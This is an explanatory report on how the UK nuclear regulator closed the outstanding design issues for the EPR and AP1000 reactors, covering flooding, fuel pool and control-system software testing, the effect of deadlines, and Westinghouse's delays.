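The first two problems were found because ONR had insisted on assuming complete pipe breaks. In the annulus, operators would have had to go to six valves and close them within 39 minutes. The designers had already assumed that the demineralised water pipe could break, because it was only 50 mm wide. The problem with this pipe was the reliance on operators to close the valves by hand, which a study found would take about two hours and 25 minutes, more than twice the time available.

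The designers chose each change by scoring several options on their safety and commercial advantages and disadvantages. For the fire-fighting water, they compared eight options, from doing nothing to double-walled pipes. In the option they chose, the sprinklers do not shut off until 20 minutes after the system detects a flood, so that a false flood signal would not immediately leave a real fire without water.

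ONR closed the issue on 2 November, although its inspector wrote in the full report that the service-water flood had "yet to be fully resolved". The remedy still depended on operators recognising the leak and acting within 36 minutes, the kind of claim ONR had objected to in the annulus. Automatic shut-off would remove that dependence, but it might mistakenly cut off a system that cools safety equipment. In one of three new assessment findings, ONR left the future licensee to show that operators could do the job reliably or else to reconsider automation.

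That was a defensible decision, since nobody had yet written the detailed procedures or designed the control-room displays that operators would use. But it means ONR could close an issue before the work was finished, if it was satisfied with how the rest would be done.

### Evidence, redesign or an agreed method

Other issues closed on very different grounds. Excluding the six on control and instrumentation, which came out of a longer dispute, 24 of the remaining 25 fall roughly into three groups. ONR did not group them this way, and several could go in more than one row.

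| What did most to close the issue | Subjects |
|---|---|
| New evidence or analysis (9) | Checks on protection from internal hazards; flying debris from burst components; containment behaviour under extreme loads; reliability of the civil design code; steam generator tube rupture; electrical systems; hydrogen control; control of radioactivity; radiation shielding |
| Redesign (8) | Dropped loads; internal flooding; boron dilution; back-up protection for frequent faults; spent fuel pool; essential support systems; fracture of critical components; lessons of Fukushima |
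| An agreed method or plan (7) | Design basis for civil structures; UK use of the French civil code; computer model of the containment; earthquake analysis; monitoring of the reactor vessel; classification of safety equipment; human factors |

The 25th issue was the consolidated final set of documents, which had to wait for the others.

Some of the evidence used to close the issues did not exist in 2011. When inspectors asked for studies confirming that cable routes and flood barriers would protect the safety trains, EDF and AREVA replied that they would carry out the UK studies at the site stage. The equivalent studies for Flamanville 3 in France were unfinished. During 2012 the companies submitted the French studies, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation accepted them as support for the generic design.

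They did much the same for hydrogen, which very hot fuel can produce in a severe accident and which exploded at Fukushima. The EPR has devices called recombiners that remove it, and EDF and AREVA showed that these could lose much of their effectiveness without endangering the containment. Part of the supporting analysis was again for Flamanville 3. That plant's design is nearly the same, so the analysis is good support, but it cannot cover the differences, and a future licensee would have to revisit it for a UK plant.

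On boron dilution, where under-borated water might reach the core, ONR read the designers' calculations and also hired a contractor to analyse the problem independently, with different computer codes and analysts. EDF and AREVA's own review led them to add interlocks that stop pumps from starting, or close valves, in some situations where dilution could occur.

**Redesign.** The spent fuel pool issue, GI-UKEPR-FS-03, arose before Fukushima because the designers had no adequate safety case for all the areas where the plant moves and stores used fuel. This fuel has to stay under water, which cools it and shields people from its radiation. Any pipe connection, door or hatch in the pool and its adjoining compartments could leak, and one compartment has a large opening in its floor for loading fuel into transport casks.

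EDF and AREVA removed some of these openings, including access doors in several compartments, and added covers to others. They put a second enclosure around the tube through which fuel travels from the reactor. They changed the procedures so that a gate separates the pool from the cask-loading compartment whenever the cover on the floor opening is open. The pool's cooling systems moved to higher safety classes, so they would have to meet stricter standards.

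The issue on essential support systems, GI-UKEPR-FS-05, led to some of the largest changes. The main safety equipment cannot work without electricity, cooling water and ventilation, but the designers had not provided a design-basis safety case for losing these services. When they worked through the possible failures, they found they needed to change a good deal of the plant. They added a storey to two of the four safeguard buildings to make room for some of the new and upgraded equipment, redesigned the control room's air conditioning, and gave the emergency boron system a back-up electricity supply.

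Adding a storey after construction had started would have been very expensive. The change also shows that an issue's eventual cost could be hard to predict from its wording, since ONR had asked for a missing analysis and the work led to an extra storey.

For the Fukushima issue, GI-UKEPR-CC-03, EDF and AREVA reviewed how the plant would cope with earthquakes, floods and the loss of power and cooling. They proposed 16 improvements, including better flood protection for emergency electrical supplies, longer-lasting emergency power, connections for mobile generators and pumps, and more instruments in the spent fuel pool. Some questions had to stay open. The best defence against external flooding is the height of the ground under the reactor, which depends on the site. ONR also asked future licensees to examine further improvements that other EPR projects were considering.

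By the end, the reference design included 82 design changes. EDF and AREVA had identified 12 of these earlier, ONR had agreed another 16 in Step 4, and the remaining 54 came during close-out. About two-thirds of the changes came after ONR had declared itself largely satisfied with the design, so interim acceptance left much more than paperwork to complete. In December 2011 ONR had claimed only that the remaining problems were resolvable, and the changes support that prediction.

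The total of 82 design changes is a poor guide to how much was redesigned. The 16 Fukushima improvements count as only five changes, while some other changes reclassify equipment without replacing it. Some changes came from experience on other EPR projects rather than from the regulator's questions. ONR had also accepted many changes in outline and left the details to the site stage.

**An agreed method or plan.** For seven issues, EDF and AREVA mainly had to show how they or a future licensee would do something. In some cases, ONR could hardly have asked for more than a method or plan. For example, an earthquake analysis depends on the ground beneath the reactor, so EDF and AREVA tested the generic design against a range of ground types and explained how to adapt the analysis to a real site.

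The human factors issue, GI-UKEPR-HF-01, is harder to judge. In 2011 ONR found no adequate safety case for human factors, and in December 2012 it concluded that the case was complete for the generic design. By then EDF and AREVA had identified the human errors that mattered most to risk and provided arguments about each. But ONR considered that they had fully substantiated only a few of their claims about what people would do after a fault. They had partly substantiated most of the claims, using what ONR called "reasonable assumptions" about maintenance, operations and procedures. A future licensee would have to confirm those assumptions.

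The classification issue, GI-UKEPR-CC-01, raises a similar doubt. Classification sets the standard each piece of equipment must meet. ONR accepted the designers' method for mechanical systems after seeing it applied to just two examples, which is a weak test of a method meant for a whole power station. It noticed that the rules could sometimes produce lower mechanical requirements than on earlier reactors, and told the future licensee to check that the results were consistent across the other systems. ONR had recognised in its *Step 4 Cross-cutting Topics Assessment of the EDF and AREVA UK EPR™* (2011) that full classification needed information from suppliers, so some of the work had to wait.

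### Did the end-of-year target weaken scrutiny?

In early September 2012, the trade publication I-Nuclear reported that ONR had closed only four of the 31 issues, with less than four months left before the designers' deadline. The article, *EDF, Areva overhaul UK EPR design review efforts to meet end-year deadline*, drew on ONR's quarterly progress report for the period to 30 June. At worst, EDF and AREVA had been about four months late with their answers. They had submitted revised resolution plans to catch up, but by June they were slightly behind those as well.

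ONR's later announcements confirm the count and show how quickly the position changed.

| Date in 2012 | Issues closed | Issues open |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March | 1 | 30 |
| Early September | 4 | 27 |
| October | 9 | 22 |
| Early November | 13 | 18 |
| Early December | 30 | 1 |
| 7 December | 31 | 0 |

In October the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Five more GDA issues closed on new reactor design* (2012) put the total closed at nine, which agrees with I-Nuclear's earlier figure of four. ONR's *Closure confirmed of four more issues on reactor design* (2012) reported the next group, which included the flooding issue. ONR's *Twelve more issues closed on UK EPR reactor design* (2012) then announced twelve closures together. ONR had closed four issues in the nine months after interim acceptance, and closed the other 27 in about three months, or roughly two a week.

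The closures were less rushed than they look from the figures, because each was the last step in work that had often been going on for months. The flooding issue was still open in September, although EDF and AREVA had submitted a revised analysis in January and ONR had already rejected part of it. Another open issue, on the rupture of a steam generator tube, mainly needed an answer to one technical question. The original plans also scheduled documents for delivery throughout 2012, so many issues would have closed late in the year even without delays.

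ONR told I-Nuclear that by then EDF and AREVA had also allocated more resources, and that ONR had enlarged its own assessment team and intensified its reviews. By mid-November the regulators were reporting better and more punctual submissions, according to *UK Says EPR Design Issues Will Be Closed By End Of Year* (Owen, 2012), a post on a pro-nuclear group's website.

There was still commercial pressure to finish. EDF Energy, the group's British company, said approval by the end of the year would come in time for its decision on whether to go ahead with the project. The rules did not require ONR to meet that date, and the interim confirmation was valid for another nine years.

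ONR answered that the revised plans would "not affect the robustness" of its assessment. The designers were delivering the same work on different dates, and ONR would close an issue only after it had received all the planned information, assessed it and found it adequate. The flooding issue supports this. ONR rejected the designers' assumptions in a year when both sides wanted to finish, which led to another report and three changes to the plant. The new review panel was an extra check, although deciding on so many issues in a few weeks must have put it under some strain.

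Assessors decided to close the last issue, which concerned consolidated documents, on 7 December, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Last issue with UK EPR reactor confirmed as closed*. The final version of the list of all documents submitted for the assessment is dated the day before. The inspectors had presumably seen earlier versions, because one day would not have been enough for a meaningful check.

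More troubling, it became clear near the end of the close-out phase that the main steam isolation valves, which can shut off the steam leaving the reactor building, also needed the special case for components that must not fail. EDF and AREVA argued that they could make such a case, but the detailed evidence was not available. The Office for Nuclear Regulation was satisfied that they could, closed the issue on fracture and left the evidence to the site stage.

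If the end-of-year date weakened scrutiny, it probably did so through decisions like this one. ONR could decide that some evidence was not needed yet, so it did not have to lower its standard for the evidence it received. Often that decision was right, because the answer depended on a site or a supplier. For the valves, ONR could have kept the issue open and asked for the evidence first, but it would then have missed the end of the year.

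## How was the dispute over the EPR's computer-based protection systems settled?

The control and instrumentation issues came closest to missing the end-of-year date. According to I-Nuclear, they were the only topic still marked almost entirely red in ONR's progress report for June 2012, which meant that closure was "in serious doubt". By then the dispute was more than three years old. EDF and AREVA met ONR's main objections to the design by adding a simple back-up that did not depend on computers, separating the computer systems more strictly and lowering the reliability they claimed for those systems. The two sides also had to agree how to prove that the software worked, and they settled on a programme of tests that could only be run once the software was finished.

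### Two computer systems with a common origin

The EPR's designers relied on two computer platforms to protect the reactor, each a family of standard hardware and basic software on which engineers build particular systems. The protection system, which shuts the reactor down and starts the emergency equipment, runs on Teleperm XS. The safety automation system, which backs up the protection system in some faults, runs on a Siemens platform, the SPPA-T2000, as do the ordinary plant controls and the operators' workstations. The SPPA-T2000's developers had worked to commercial rather than nuclear standards, and conventional power stations had used it since about 1993.

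According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), inspectors reviewed this arrangement in Step 3 and thought it too complex. The same company had originally developed both platforms, so both might contain the same mistake. The systems also exchanged so much information that the inspectors considered the independence of the protection system "significantly compromised".

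They were particularly worried about which way data could flow between systems. British practice sorts control and instrumentation into three safety classes (Class 1 is the most important) and normally allows a safety system to send data to systems of a lower class but not to receive data from them. In the EPR, the Class 3 workstations could send signals to the Class 1 protection system, including "permissives", which enable or block protective functions. The operators also had no Class 1 displays or manual controls to fall back on in either the main control room or the remote shutdown station.

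The inspectors also doubted the reliability claims. Reliability is usually measured by the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system will fail to act when needed. EDF and AREVA claimed 1 in 100,000 for the common parts of the protection system and 1 in 10,000 for the SPPA-T2000. The normal limit for a computer-based system under nuclear standards and guidance was 1 in 10,000. The first claim was ten times lower than that, and the second was at the limit even though the SPPA-T2000 platform had not been developed to nuclear standards. ONR thought the claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate".

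The designers could not simply claim lower reliability for the protection systems, because when they tried less demanding values in their risk analysis, the plant's estimated risk rose close to or above the Basic Safety Levels, the upper limits in the Safety Assessment Principles. An acceptable risk estimate therefore depended on reliability figures that ONR did not believe anyone could prove.

These concerns led to the Regulatory Issue of April 2009, RI-UKEPR-002. That year ONR published a joint statement with the French and Finnish regulators, who were overseeing the construction of EPRs with the same two platforms. The three regulators agreed that the designers had to show that the safety systems were adequate and independent of the systems used for normal operation. They did not agree on a single remedy, and each was to take account of its own country's rules and licensees' requirements.

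The French regulator lifted its reservations about Flamanville 3 in April 2012, I-Nuclear reported, but planned to analyse the detailed design further before commissioning. ONR's issues were still open that September. Its spokeswoman said the EPRs' systems looked similar but had "real differences", so the regulators did not all have the same concerns.

### A back-up without a computer

EDF and AREVA responded to the Regulatory Issue with several commitments. The protection system would send data over the network to less important systems but would not receive any from them, except where justified case by case. Operators would get Class 1 displays and controls, including a new terminal for the commands they had previously sent from the Class 3 workstations. The designers also lowered their reliability claims and added a third protection system.

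| System | Original claim (failures per demand) | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Protection system (Teleperm XS) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| SPPA-T2000 platform | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised safety system | Not in the design | 1 in 1,000 |

The third, non-computerised safety system made the lower claims acceptable because it could still shut down the reactor and keep it safe if both computer platforms failed. The revised safety case put the chance of losing both platforms at 1 in a million, the product of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. But multiplying these figures is valid only if the two platforms fail independently. A shared fault could make the real chance much higher, so much of the later work involved looking for things the systems had in common.

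ONR had seen very little of the new design when it closed the Regulatory Issue on the basis of these commitments. Six GDA Issues took up the unfinished work, and the last of them, CI-06, was titled "Absence of Adequate C&I Architecture" in ONR's interim confirmation of design acceptance.

**CI-01** concerned the new back-up. The designers chose UNICORN, a platform from an AREVA company that uses fairly simple electronics for the safety functions. Its computerised parts only report its status and log data. It has four sets of equipment, one in each division of the plant, and acts automatically when any two of them signal that action is needed. Operators can also use it by hand, but the safety case relies on manual operation only after the first 30 minutes.

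EDF and AREVA submitted 24 documents on the back-up. The most important was a "basis of safety case", which explained what the back-up would do, which standards it would meet and how they would eventually prove this. The inspectors asked, among other things, how operators would know the back-up's status if the computerised workstations had failed. The designers agreed to show the status on the conventional control panel as well.

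The Office for Nuclear Regulation closed the issue even though UNICORN's modules were still being developed and the reliability figures came from existing modules that AREVA would have to modify. It was partly reassured by AREVA's use of the same underlying technology elsewhere. The future licensee would have to complete the design and confirm its reliability before the equipment arrived on site.

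### What the systems still had in common

**CI-06** contained nine actions. During this work, EDF and AREVA compared the two computer platforms and found that both used some of the same hardware and software components, which confirmed the original concern about common origins. They proposed to replace firmware in Teleperm XS and a communications chip in the SPPA-T2000, and to keep two other components out of the SPPA-T2000.

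They also wrote criteria for judging how different two systems were. For example, the lowest level for the people involved required different designers, and the next required separate management teams that did not communicate directly. The criteria were inconsistent between pieces of equipment, so level 1 in one document could be level 2 in another. ONR left the future licensee to resolve these inconsistencies and to complete the comparison on the final designs.

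Different computers are of limited use if they all depend on the same sensor. The inspectors found that, for many protective actions, every safety system relied on a single plant measurement, such as one kind of pressure reading. EDF and AREVA replied that in most of these cases there was no suitable second measurement. For those cases, they agreed to use sensors that measured the same thing by different physical principles, as Sizewell B does, if reasonably practicable.

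The modules that process the sensors' signals had a similar weakness. The designers had introduced two types so that one defect could not disable them all, but in a few cases they had put one type in two of the four divisions and the other type in the remaining two. A defect in one type would then disable two divisions. If a third was out of service for maintenance, only one would be working and the voting logic needed two, so the designers rearranged the modules.

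EDF and AREVA proposed that the non-computerised back-up should share sensors with the safety automation system, based on a preliminary estimate of the risk. If fuller calculations did not support this, they would consider giving each system its own sensors, which could affect the plant's layout. ONR recorded the matter as an assessment finding, but told the licensee to settle it before pouring safety-related concrete for the nuclear island. Under the regulators' 2010 definitions, a question that had to be settled that early looks more like a GDA Issue.

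ONR also wanted proof that the Class 3 workstations could not interfere with the Class 2 safety automation system. The designers first described the electrical isolation and physical separation between them, but this did not address commands that are wrong without being electrically faulty. When ONR asked again, they examined seven kinds of bad command, such as one sent at the wrong time or to the wrong piece of equipment. They concluded that a spurious but valid command would affect at most one division, but then found that some grouped commands go to all four divisions at once. ONR left the analysis of those commands to the site stage.

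Two of the smaller actions show how much the standard for closing an action could vary. For one of them, ONR had asked why the controls on the conventional panel were not live during normal operation, as they were in the Finnish and American versions of the EPR. EDF and AREVA said they preferred operators to use one set of controls at a time. ONR's human factors specialists agreed, and the action closed with no change to the design.

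The other action concerned how quickly signals travelled over the Class 3 networks. In an initial test the response took 1.7 seconds, longer than the 1.5 seconds the designers required. The designers said this limit was an operational target unrelated to safety, and they planned more tests. In its detailed report, ONR said that "sufficient progress" had been made to close the action, but that slow responses might lead operators to lose confidence in their workstations. ONR was more reassuring in its public summary of December 2012, where it said the analysis of response times "demonstrates that these are adequate" and did not mention the missed target.

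**CI-05** arose because part of the design went out of date during the assessment. EDF and AREVA's submission relied on the S5 version of the SPPA-T2000, which would not be available for a British station. They submitted 14 documents on its successor, S7. ONR checked a sample and accepted that the developers' methods were essentially the same and that the change would not harm safety. It still wanted the licensee to address the French regulator's doubt about test records from the platform's original development.

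**CI-04** was about "smart" devices, which are components with built-in software, such as sensors and valve controllers. They appear throughout the plant's electrical, cooling and ventilation systems, and their makers are often reluctant to disclose how they work. EDF and AREVA had wanted to leave the subject out of GDA, but ONR refused because it knew from existing reactors that justifying such devices takes a long time and could cause expensive delays later. The designers developed a method and tried it on a temperature transmitter for the protection system and a chart recorder. They delivered trial reports on the recorder but only progress reports on the transmitter, the more important device.

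**CI-03** mainly required EDF and AREVA to make the safety case possible to follow. They broke six broad claims into 40 more specific ones, each with its argument and a reference to the evidence. ONR sampled the areas where it had found gaps during Step 4 and was satisfied that the companies had closed them.

### The two legs of the software case

CI-02 concerned the software of the protection system itself. Under British good practice, the safety case for a complex Class 1 system has two "legs". The first, production excellence, is evidence that the developers followed nuclear standards, controlled quality and checked the product at each stage. In the second, independent confidence building, people other than the developers examine the finished product. The second leg is needed because careful developers can still make mistakes, and complex software can face too many combinations of conditions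 to test them all.

EDF and AREVA were unfamiliar with the second leg when the assessment began. At the end of Step 4 they still had no full plan for it, and they questioned whether the methods were mature enough to use. ONR therefore wanted pilot studies to show that three techniques would work on this system.

The first was static analysis, in which analysts examine the program without running it. They turn its specification into mathematical form and check whether the code does what the specification requires. The pilot study used MALPAS, a British set of tools, on some of the more difficult parts of the specification. EDF and AREVA concluded that they could analyse nearly all of the protection system's software this way. The exception was a module that sets up the basic software for the particular application, for which they proposed to work backwards from the code to its function.

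The second technique, source-to-code comparison, looks for errors introduced when the compiler, another program, translates the source code into the binary instructions that the computer runs. Static analysis of the source code cannot detect these errors. Engineers translate the binary instructions back into the original language, using different algorithms from the compiler's, and compare the result with the source code. Sizewell B's protection system had been through a similar check. EDF and AREVA agreed to do the comparison for the "core" units, which decide when to shut the reactor down or start emergency equipment. For the "interface" units, through which operators send permissives and resets, they would do it only if they could automate enough of the work.

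The third technique, statistical testing, caused the sharpest disagreement. Testers feed the system many simulated plant events, chosen at random to resemble the demands it might face, and check that it responds correctly each time. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asked for 50,000 tests in *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, the text of the issue. EDF and AREVA's *Resolution Plan for GI-UKEPR-CI-02* (2011) restates their offer of 5,000 tests on the real type of equipment, with the possibility of 50,000 on a simulator as a research project.

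Inspectors wanted all 50,000 tests run on representative hardware rather than a simulator. They had already noticed that one of the designers' simulation tools used a different compiler version from the real system, so tests on it would run slightly different binary code.

### Why 50,000 tests?

ONR said its figure came from "standard statistical theory", without giving the calculation. The usual one is short. Suppose that a system fails on a proportion *p* of demands. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want a run of passes so long that a system this unreliable would be very unlikely to achieve it. For a confidence level *C*, such as 95%, they need (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free tests:

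*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

The close-out report gives a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the core units and 1 in 1,000 for the interface units. The formula gives these results, rounded:

| Failure probability per demand | Where the designers claimed it | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | SPPA-T2000, revised | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Protection system interface units | 3,000 | 4,600 |
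| 1 in 10,000 | Protection system core units | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Protection system, original claim | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The designers offered to run 5,000 tests, which would have been about right for a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands but was far too few for the stronger claim they were making. A system that failed once in 10,000 demands would have about a 61% chance of passing all 5,000 tests, so passing them would have been weak evidence for that claim.

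The table also shows that the designers reduced the number of tests needed by lowering their claim. Their original figure would have required hundreds of thousands of tests, and the 1 in a million they claimed for the two platforms together would have required about three million. Nobody proposed to test the combined figure directly, so the evidence that the platforms were different was very important.

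EDF and AREVA eventually agreed to 50,000 tests. They would run 46,500 on equipment set up like one of the protection system's four divisions, and 500 on equipment set up like each of the other three. The remaining 2,000 would target functions that not all four divisions perform. The figure of 46,500 is just above the 46,050 tests that the formula requires for 99% confidence, so the planners were probably aiming for that level. For the SPPA-T2000, where the claim was only 1 in 100, they agreed to 500 tests based on the same principles, again slightly more than 99% confidence requires.

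Software common to all four divisions gets nearly all the testing, but a function found in only one or two of them may get a few hundred tests, too few to support the figure of 1 in 10,000 by this method alone. For those functions, the case has to rely more on the other two techniques and on the production records.

Even the long run of tests supports the claim only on certain assumptions. The tests have to be independent, so the system must not carry over anything from one test that affects the next. They have to include events in roughly the same proportions as real demands would. If the testers leave out a rare kind of accident, 50,000 passes are no evidence of how the system would handle it. The testers also have to notice every failure, which requires a reliable way of working out the correct response to each event. If they worked out the responses from the same specification the programmers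 used, they would not detect a mistake in it.

The formula also assumes no failures. If one occurred and the engineers corrected the software, they would have a different program, and strictly speaking the count should start again. For the same reason, ONR wanted the tests done on the final version of the software, after the manufacturer had completed its own factory tests.

"99% confidence" means that a system failing more than 1 time in 10,000 would have had at least a 99% chance of failing one or more of the tests. It is easily misread as a 99% probability that the software is good enough, or even as proof that the software contains no errors.

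### Closing the issue before the tests

ONR closed CI-02 before anyone had run the 50,000 tests. EDF and AREVA had given it six documents containing the results of the pilot studies and an agreed programme. ONR made the programme an assessment finding, which the licensee would have to complete before raising the reactor's power.

This was consistent with the terms of the issue. In 2011 ONR had asked for a programme "to be fully defined and agreed", and it had never made the test results a condition of full confirmation. It could not sensibly have done so, because the UK version of the software did not exist in 2012. The samples that the inspectors had examined came largely from Flamanville 3, and tests on that software would have had to be repeated on the final UK version.

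At the design stage, ONR could make sure that the tests were feasible and that the licensee would leave enough time for them. It thought the likely plant events were well enough understood to estimate how long the tests would take, and it wanted the estimate early so that testing would not delay the start of operation. The design changes also helped, because a lower claim on the protection system and an independent back-up meant that less depended on the software than in 2009.

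There are still good reasons to be uneasy, because a pilot study can show that a technique works on this kind of software without showing that the finished software will pass. The Office for Nuclear Regulation blurred this difference in its summary by saying that the two legs together "will ensure" a very low likelihood of any error remaining. As of December 2012, testing had neither revealed an error nor given grounds for confidence that failures are rare.

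Parts of the programme were also still undecided, although it had been described as "fully defined". EDF and AREVA did not yet know whether they could use their preferred method for checking how tasks running at the same time might interfere with one another. This depended on outside research, and they had named manual review as a possible alternative. They had also not decided whether source-to-code comparison was practicable for the interface units.

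The timing is perhaps the most serious objection. GDA was meant to raise questions early, but the most direct evidence about the protection software would arrive when the station was nearly ready to run. If the tests went badly, the licensee would have to correct the software and repeat the tests, or defend a weaker reliability claim, while a finished power station stood idle. ONR could still refuse permission, but everyone involved would know that a refusal would be very expensive for the licensee.

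Waiting would not have avoided this, because the final software has to come late in any project of this kind. But ONR could have asked for an intermediate result before closing the issue, such as several thousand statistical tests on the Flamanville 3 software. Although these would not have counted towards the British total, ONR could have used them to try out the test equipment and the method of judging the results, and they might have exposed faults common to both versions of the software.

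## Why did the AP1000's 51 issues take until March 2017?

Westinghouse was not taking part in the assessment for about half of that time. It paused in December 2011, as soon as it had the interim confirmation, and resumed in August 2014, according to the timeline of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The remaining work took another 31 months, compared with 12 for the EPR. The AP1000 had 20 more issues to close than the EPR, its design had changed since ONR accepted it, and some issues turned out to be harder than they had looked in 2011.

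### A customer for the reactor

Westinghouse had been waiting for a British customer, and it returned to the assessment for NuGen, which planned three AP1000s at Moorside in West Cumbria and expected to operate them from 2024. Toshiba, the Japanese group that owned most of Westinghouse, had taken control of NuGen in June 2014, so the reactor's designer and its only British customer had the same parent.

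The rules set no deadline, so the delay was allowed, but the resolution plans were out of date. Westinghouse revised them, and ONR published the new versions to make the timing clearer. The new dates could slip too. A March 2015 chart of Westinghouse's work on one issue, the return of condensed steam to a cooling tank, ended in March 2016 (Westinghouse, 2015). ONR finished its report on that issue a year after that date.

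### What the pause did to the accepted design

The interim confirmation from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) covered the AP1000 design as it stood on 16 September 2010. Westinghouse kept developing the reactor because it was building AP1000s in China and the United States. When it returned to the UK assessment, it moved the UK design reference point to 31 January 2015. Between those dates it approved more than 1,500 minor design changes and 63 significant ones, according to ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017). Many ONR closure reports share that title, and this one covers the issue on consolidated documents.

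"Significant" here means category 1 or 2 on a four-point UK scale of a change's potential effect on safety. Westinghouse needed ONR's agreement to bring these changes into the assessment, while changes in categories 3 and 4 entered the assessment automatically. Westinghouse submitted nine more category 1 or 2 changes during the close-out, and ONR accepted the changes in batches between February and September 2016.

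ONR therefore depended on Westinghouse to categorise the smaller changes correctly. It had reason to check, because in Step 4 its inspectors had found the company applying the categories inconsistently. Westinghouse promised better training, and ONR later examined the forms for 11 changes and found no inconsistencies. Eleven was a small sample of so many changes, but ONR also gained confidence from several meetings about how the company controlled its design.

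Westinghouse did not intend to start detailed design work on changes made only for the UK until it had arrangements in place with a British customer. The safety report could therefore take credit for a feature that Westinghouse had committed to but not yet designed in detail, while the underlying design documents still described the standard plant.

The new design cast doubt on some conclusions that ONR had already reached. ONR had undertaken not to reopen settled matters unless the design changed, which it now had. The problem was clearest in the fault analysis, which predicts how the reactor would behave in an accident. Even in Step 4, most of Westinghouse's calculations were several years older than the design they were supposed to describe, and ONR had raised an issue, FS-02, asking the company to show that they still applied. In its closure report on that issue, the Office for Nuclear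 Regulation (2017) admitted that it had based its earlier conclusions on a "somewhat amorphous design" and said the issue was "possibly more important now than when it was originally written".

Westinghouse replaced most of the old calculations with a set from 2015 and kept a smaller group from 2010 for faults that only the UK safety case considered. This brought many hundreds of new pages into the assessment. ONR wrote that Westinghouse's response could in principle have reopened almost all of its earlier work on faults. The inspector instead asked Westinghouse to explain how the changes affected the old results, and assumed at the start that the differences would be small enough for the 2011 conclusions to stand. The inspector later judged that they were small enough, and a contractor's detailed review supported that judgement. This was a practical way to avoid repeating years of work,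 but it would have been more reassuring if the earlier conclusions had applied to a stable design.

ONR had also published a new edition of its Safety Assessment Principles in 2014, prompted by Fukushima, and inspectors used it for the close-out. They did not repeat the Step 4 assessment against it, so the AP1000's final acceptance rests on both the 2006 and 2014 editions. The reliance on two editions is less worrying because the Chief Nuclear Inspector's review of the accident had found no significant gaps in the 2006 edition.

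### 1,020 meetings and a different panel

Closing out the issues took almost 6,000 days of staff time at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), for which Westinghouse paid about £11.5 million, according to ONR's 2017 summary. ONR also placed 14 outside contracts, worth about £2.47 million.

| | UK EPR | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | 31 | 51 |
| Active close-out | December 2011 to December 2012 | August 2014 to March 2017 |
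| Cost of ONR's work | £7.5 million | £11.5 million |
| Documents submitted | About 450 | About 600 |
| Formal questions from ONR | 165 | About 500 |

It is unclear from ONR's wording whether the £11.5 million includes the outside contracts. Either way, the cost per issue was similar, at about £240,000 for the EPR and between £225,000 and £275,000 for the AP1000. But ONR asked roughly ten questions per AP1000 issue, twice as many as for the EPR, and held about 20 meetings per issue with Westinghouse.

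ONR formally closed all 51 issues within about five months, the first on 14 October 2016 and the last on 21 March 2017, after closing none for more than two years. The closures were bunched partly because ONR had changed its procedure. It now waited to close an issue until it had approved the final assessment report, whereas for the EPR it had closed issues by letter and explained later. ONR published 42 reports covering all 51 issues alongside its decision, so outsiders did not have to wait months for the reasoning.

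Before that, the inspector had to present the case for closure to a panel called the regulatory review meeting. The panel asked whether Westinghouse had delivered everything in its resolution plan and answered all the questions, whether the inspector had drafted any assessment findings, and whether the information was adequate. If satisfied, it agreed to close the issue in principle. ONR had asked much the same about the EPR but had also wanted separate confirmation that the designers had identified all the relevant design changes.

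Like the EPR's panel, this one challenged the inspectors, but its members were the managers running the assessments, and the head of GDA chaired it. They had a stake in finishing the programme, so they were arguably less independent. After the panel had dealt with the individual issues, ONR made further checks on the decision to give the full confirmation. Its independent assurance staff oversaw the panel's decision, a programme board ratified it, and the Chief Nuclear Inspector made the final decision.

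### Getting the water back to the tank

The issue on condensate return, FS-06, concerned the AP1000's ability to cool itself without pumps, one of the design's main attractions. If the plant loses its normal cooling but the reactor's pipework is intact, hot water from the reactor circulates through a heat exchanger in a large tank inside the containment. The water in the tank boils, and the steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel, which is cooled by water running down its outside. The condensed water flows down the wall into a gutter and back to the tank, but some of it drips off or drains elsewhere on the way. If too much is lost, the water level in the tank falls below the heat exchanger, which then stops working.

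Westinghouse had claimed that this loop could cool the reactor indefinitely. Westinghouse's original *Resolution Plan for GI-AP1000-FS-06* called for evidence that 95% of the condensed water would return to the tank. ONR had found no detailed justification for the assumed return rate. Westinghouse's longest accident calculation for this kind of fault covered only about nine hours, although the safety case claimed the system would work for 72 hours.

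The same weakness affected every AP1000, so Westinghouse worked on it for its American and Chinese customers during the pause. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's closure report (2017), engineers ranked the physical effects that mattered most, then built a test rig that reproduced sections of the containment wall and ran water down it. Two obstructions circle the real wall: a stiffening ring and a girder that carries the main crane. The designers had expected water to pass through gaps at the corners of the girder's 80 welded boxes, but too little did in the tests.

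Westinghouse therefore blocked the gaps and added downspouts to carry water from the girder and the ring to the gutter. It changed the lip above the gutter to catch more water and put extra gutters over the airlock and the equipment hatch. A later design review found that the downspouts would not catch water that condensed inside the boxes, so the company sealed the bottoms of the boxes and added four more downspouts.

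ONR's contractor, Amec Foster Wheeler, doubted some of the assumptions Westinghouse had drawn from the tests. The tests had not used realistic temperatures, and slight misalignments between the steel plates of the dome might make more water drip off than Westinghouse had allowed for. Westinghouse replied with results from a second test programme, which used realistic temperatures and pressures and the worst permitted misalignments. These results supported its original assumptions. Westinghouse had not formally submitted them to the other regulators, but ONR's inspector considered them important for closing the issue.

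Using cautious assumptions, Westinghouse showed that the system would keep the reactor stable for 72 hours, as ONR had asked. It could show that the reactor would cool to the target of 215.6°C within 36 hours only by using more realistic values for the reactor's power and the heat remaining in the fuel. It also reduced its claim about how long the system would work from indefinitely to at least 14 days.

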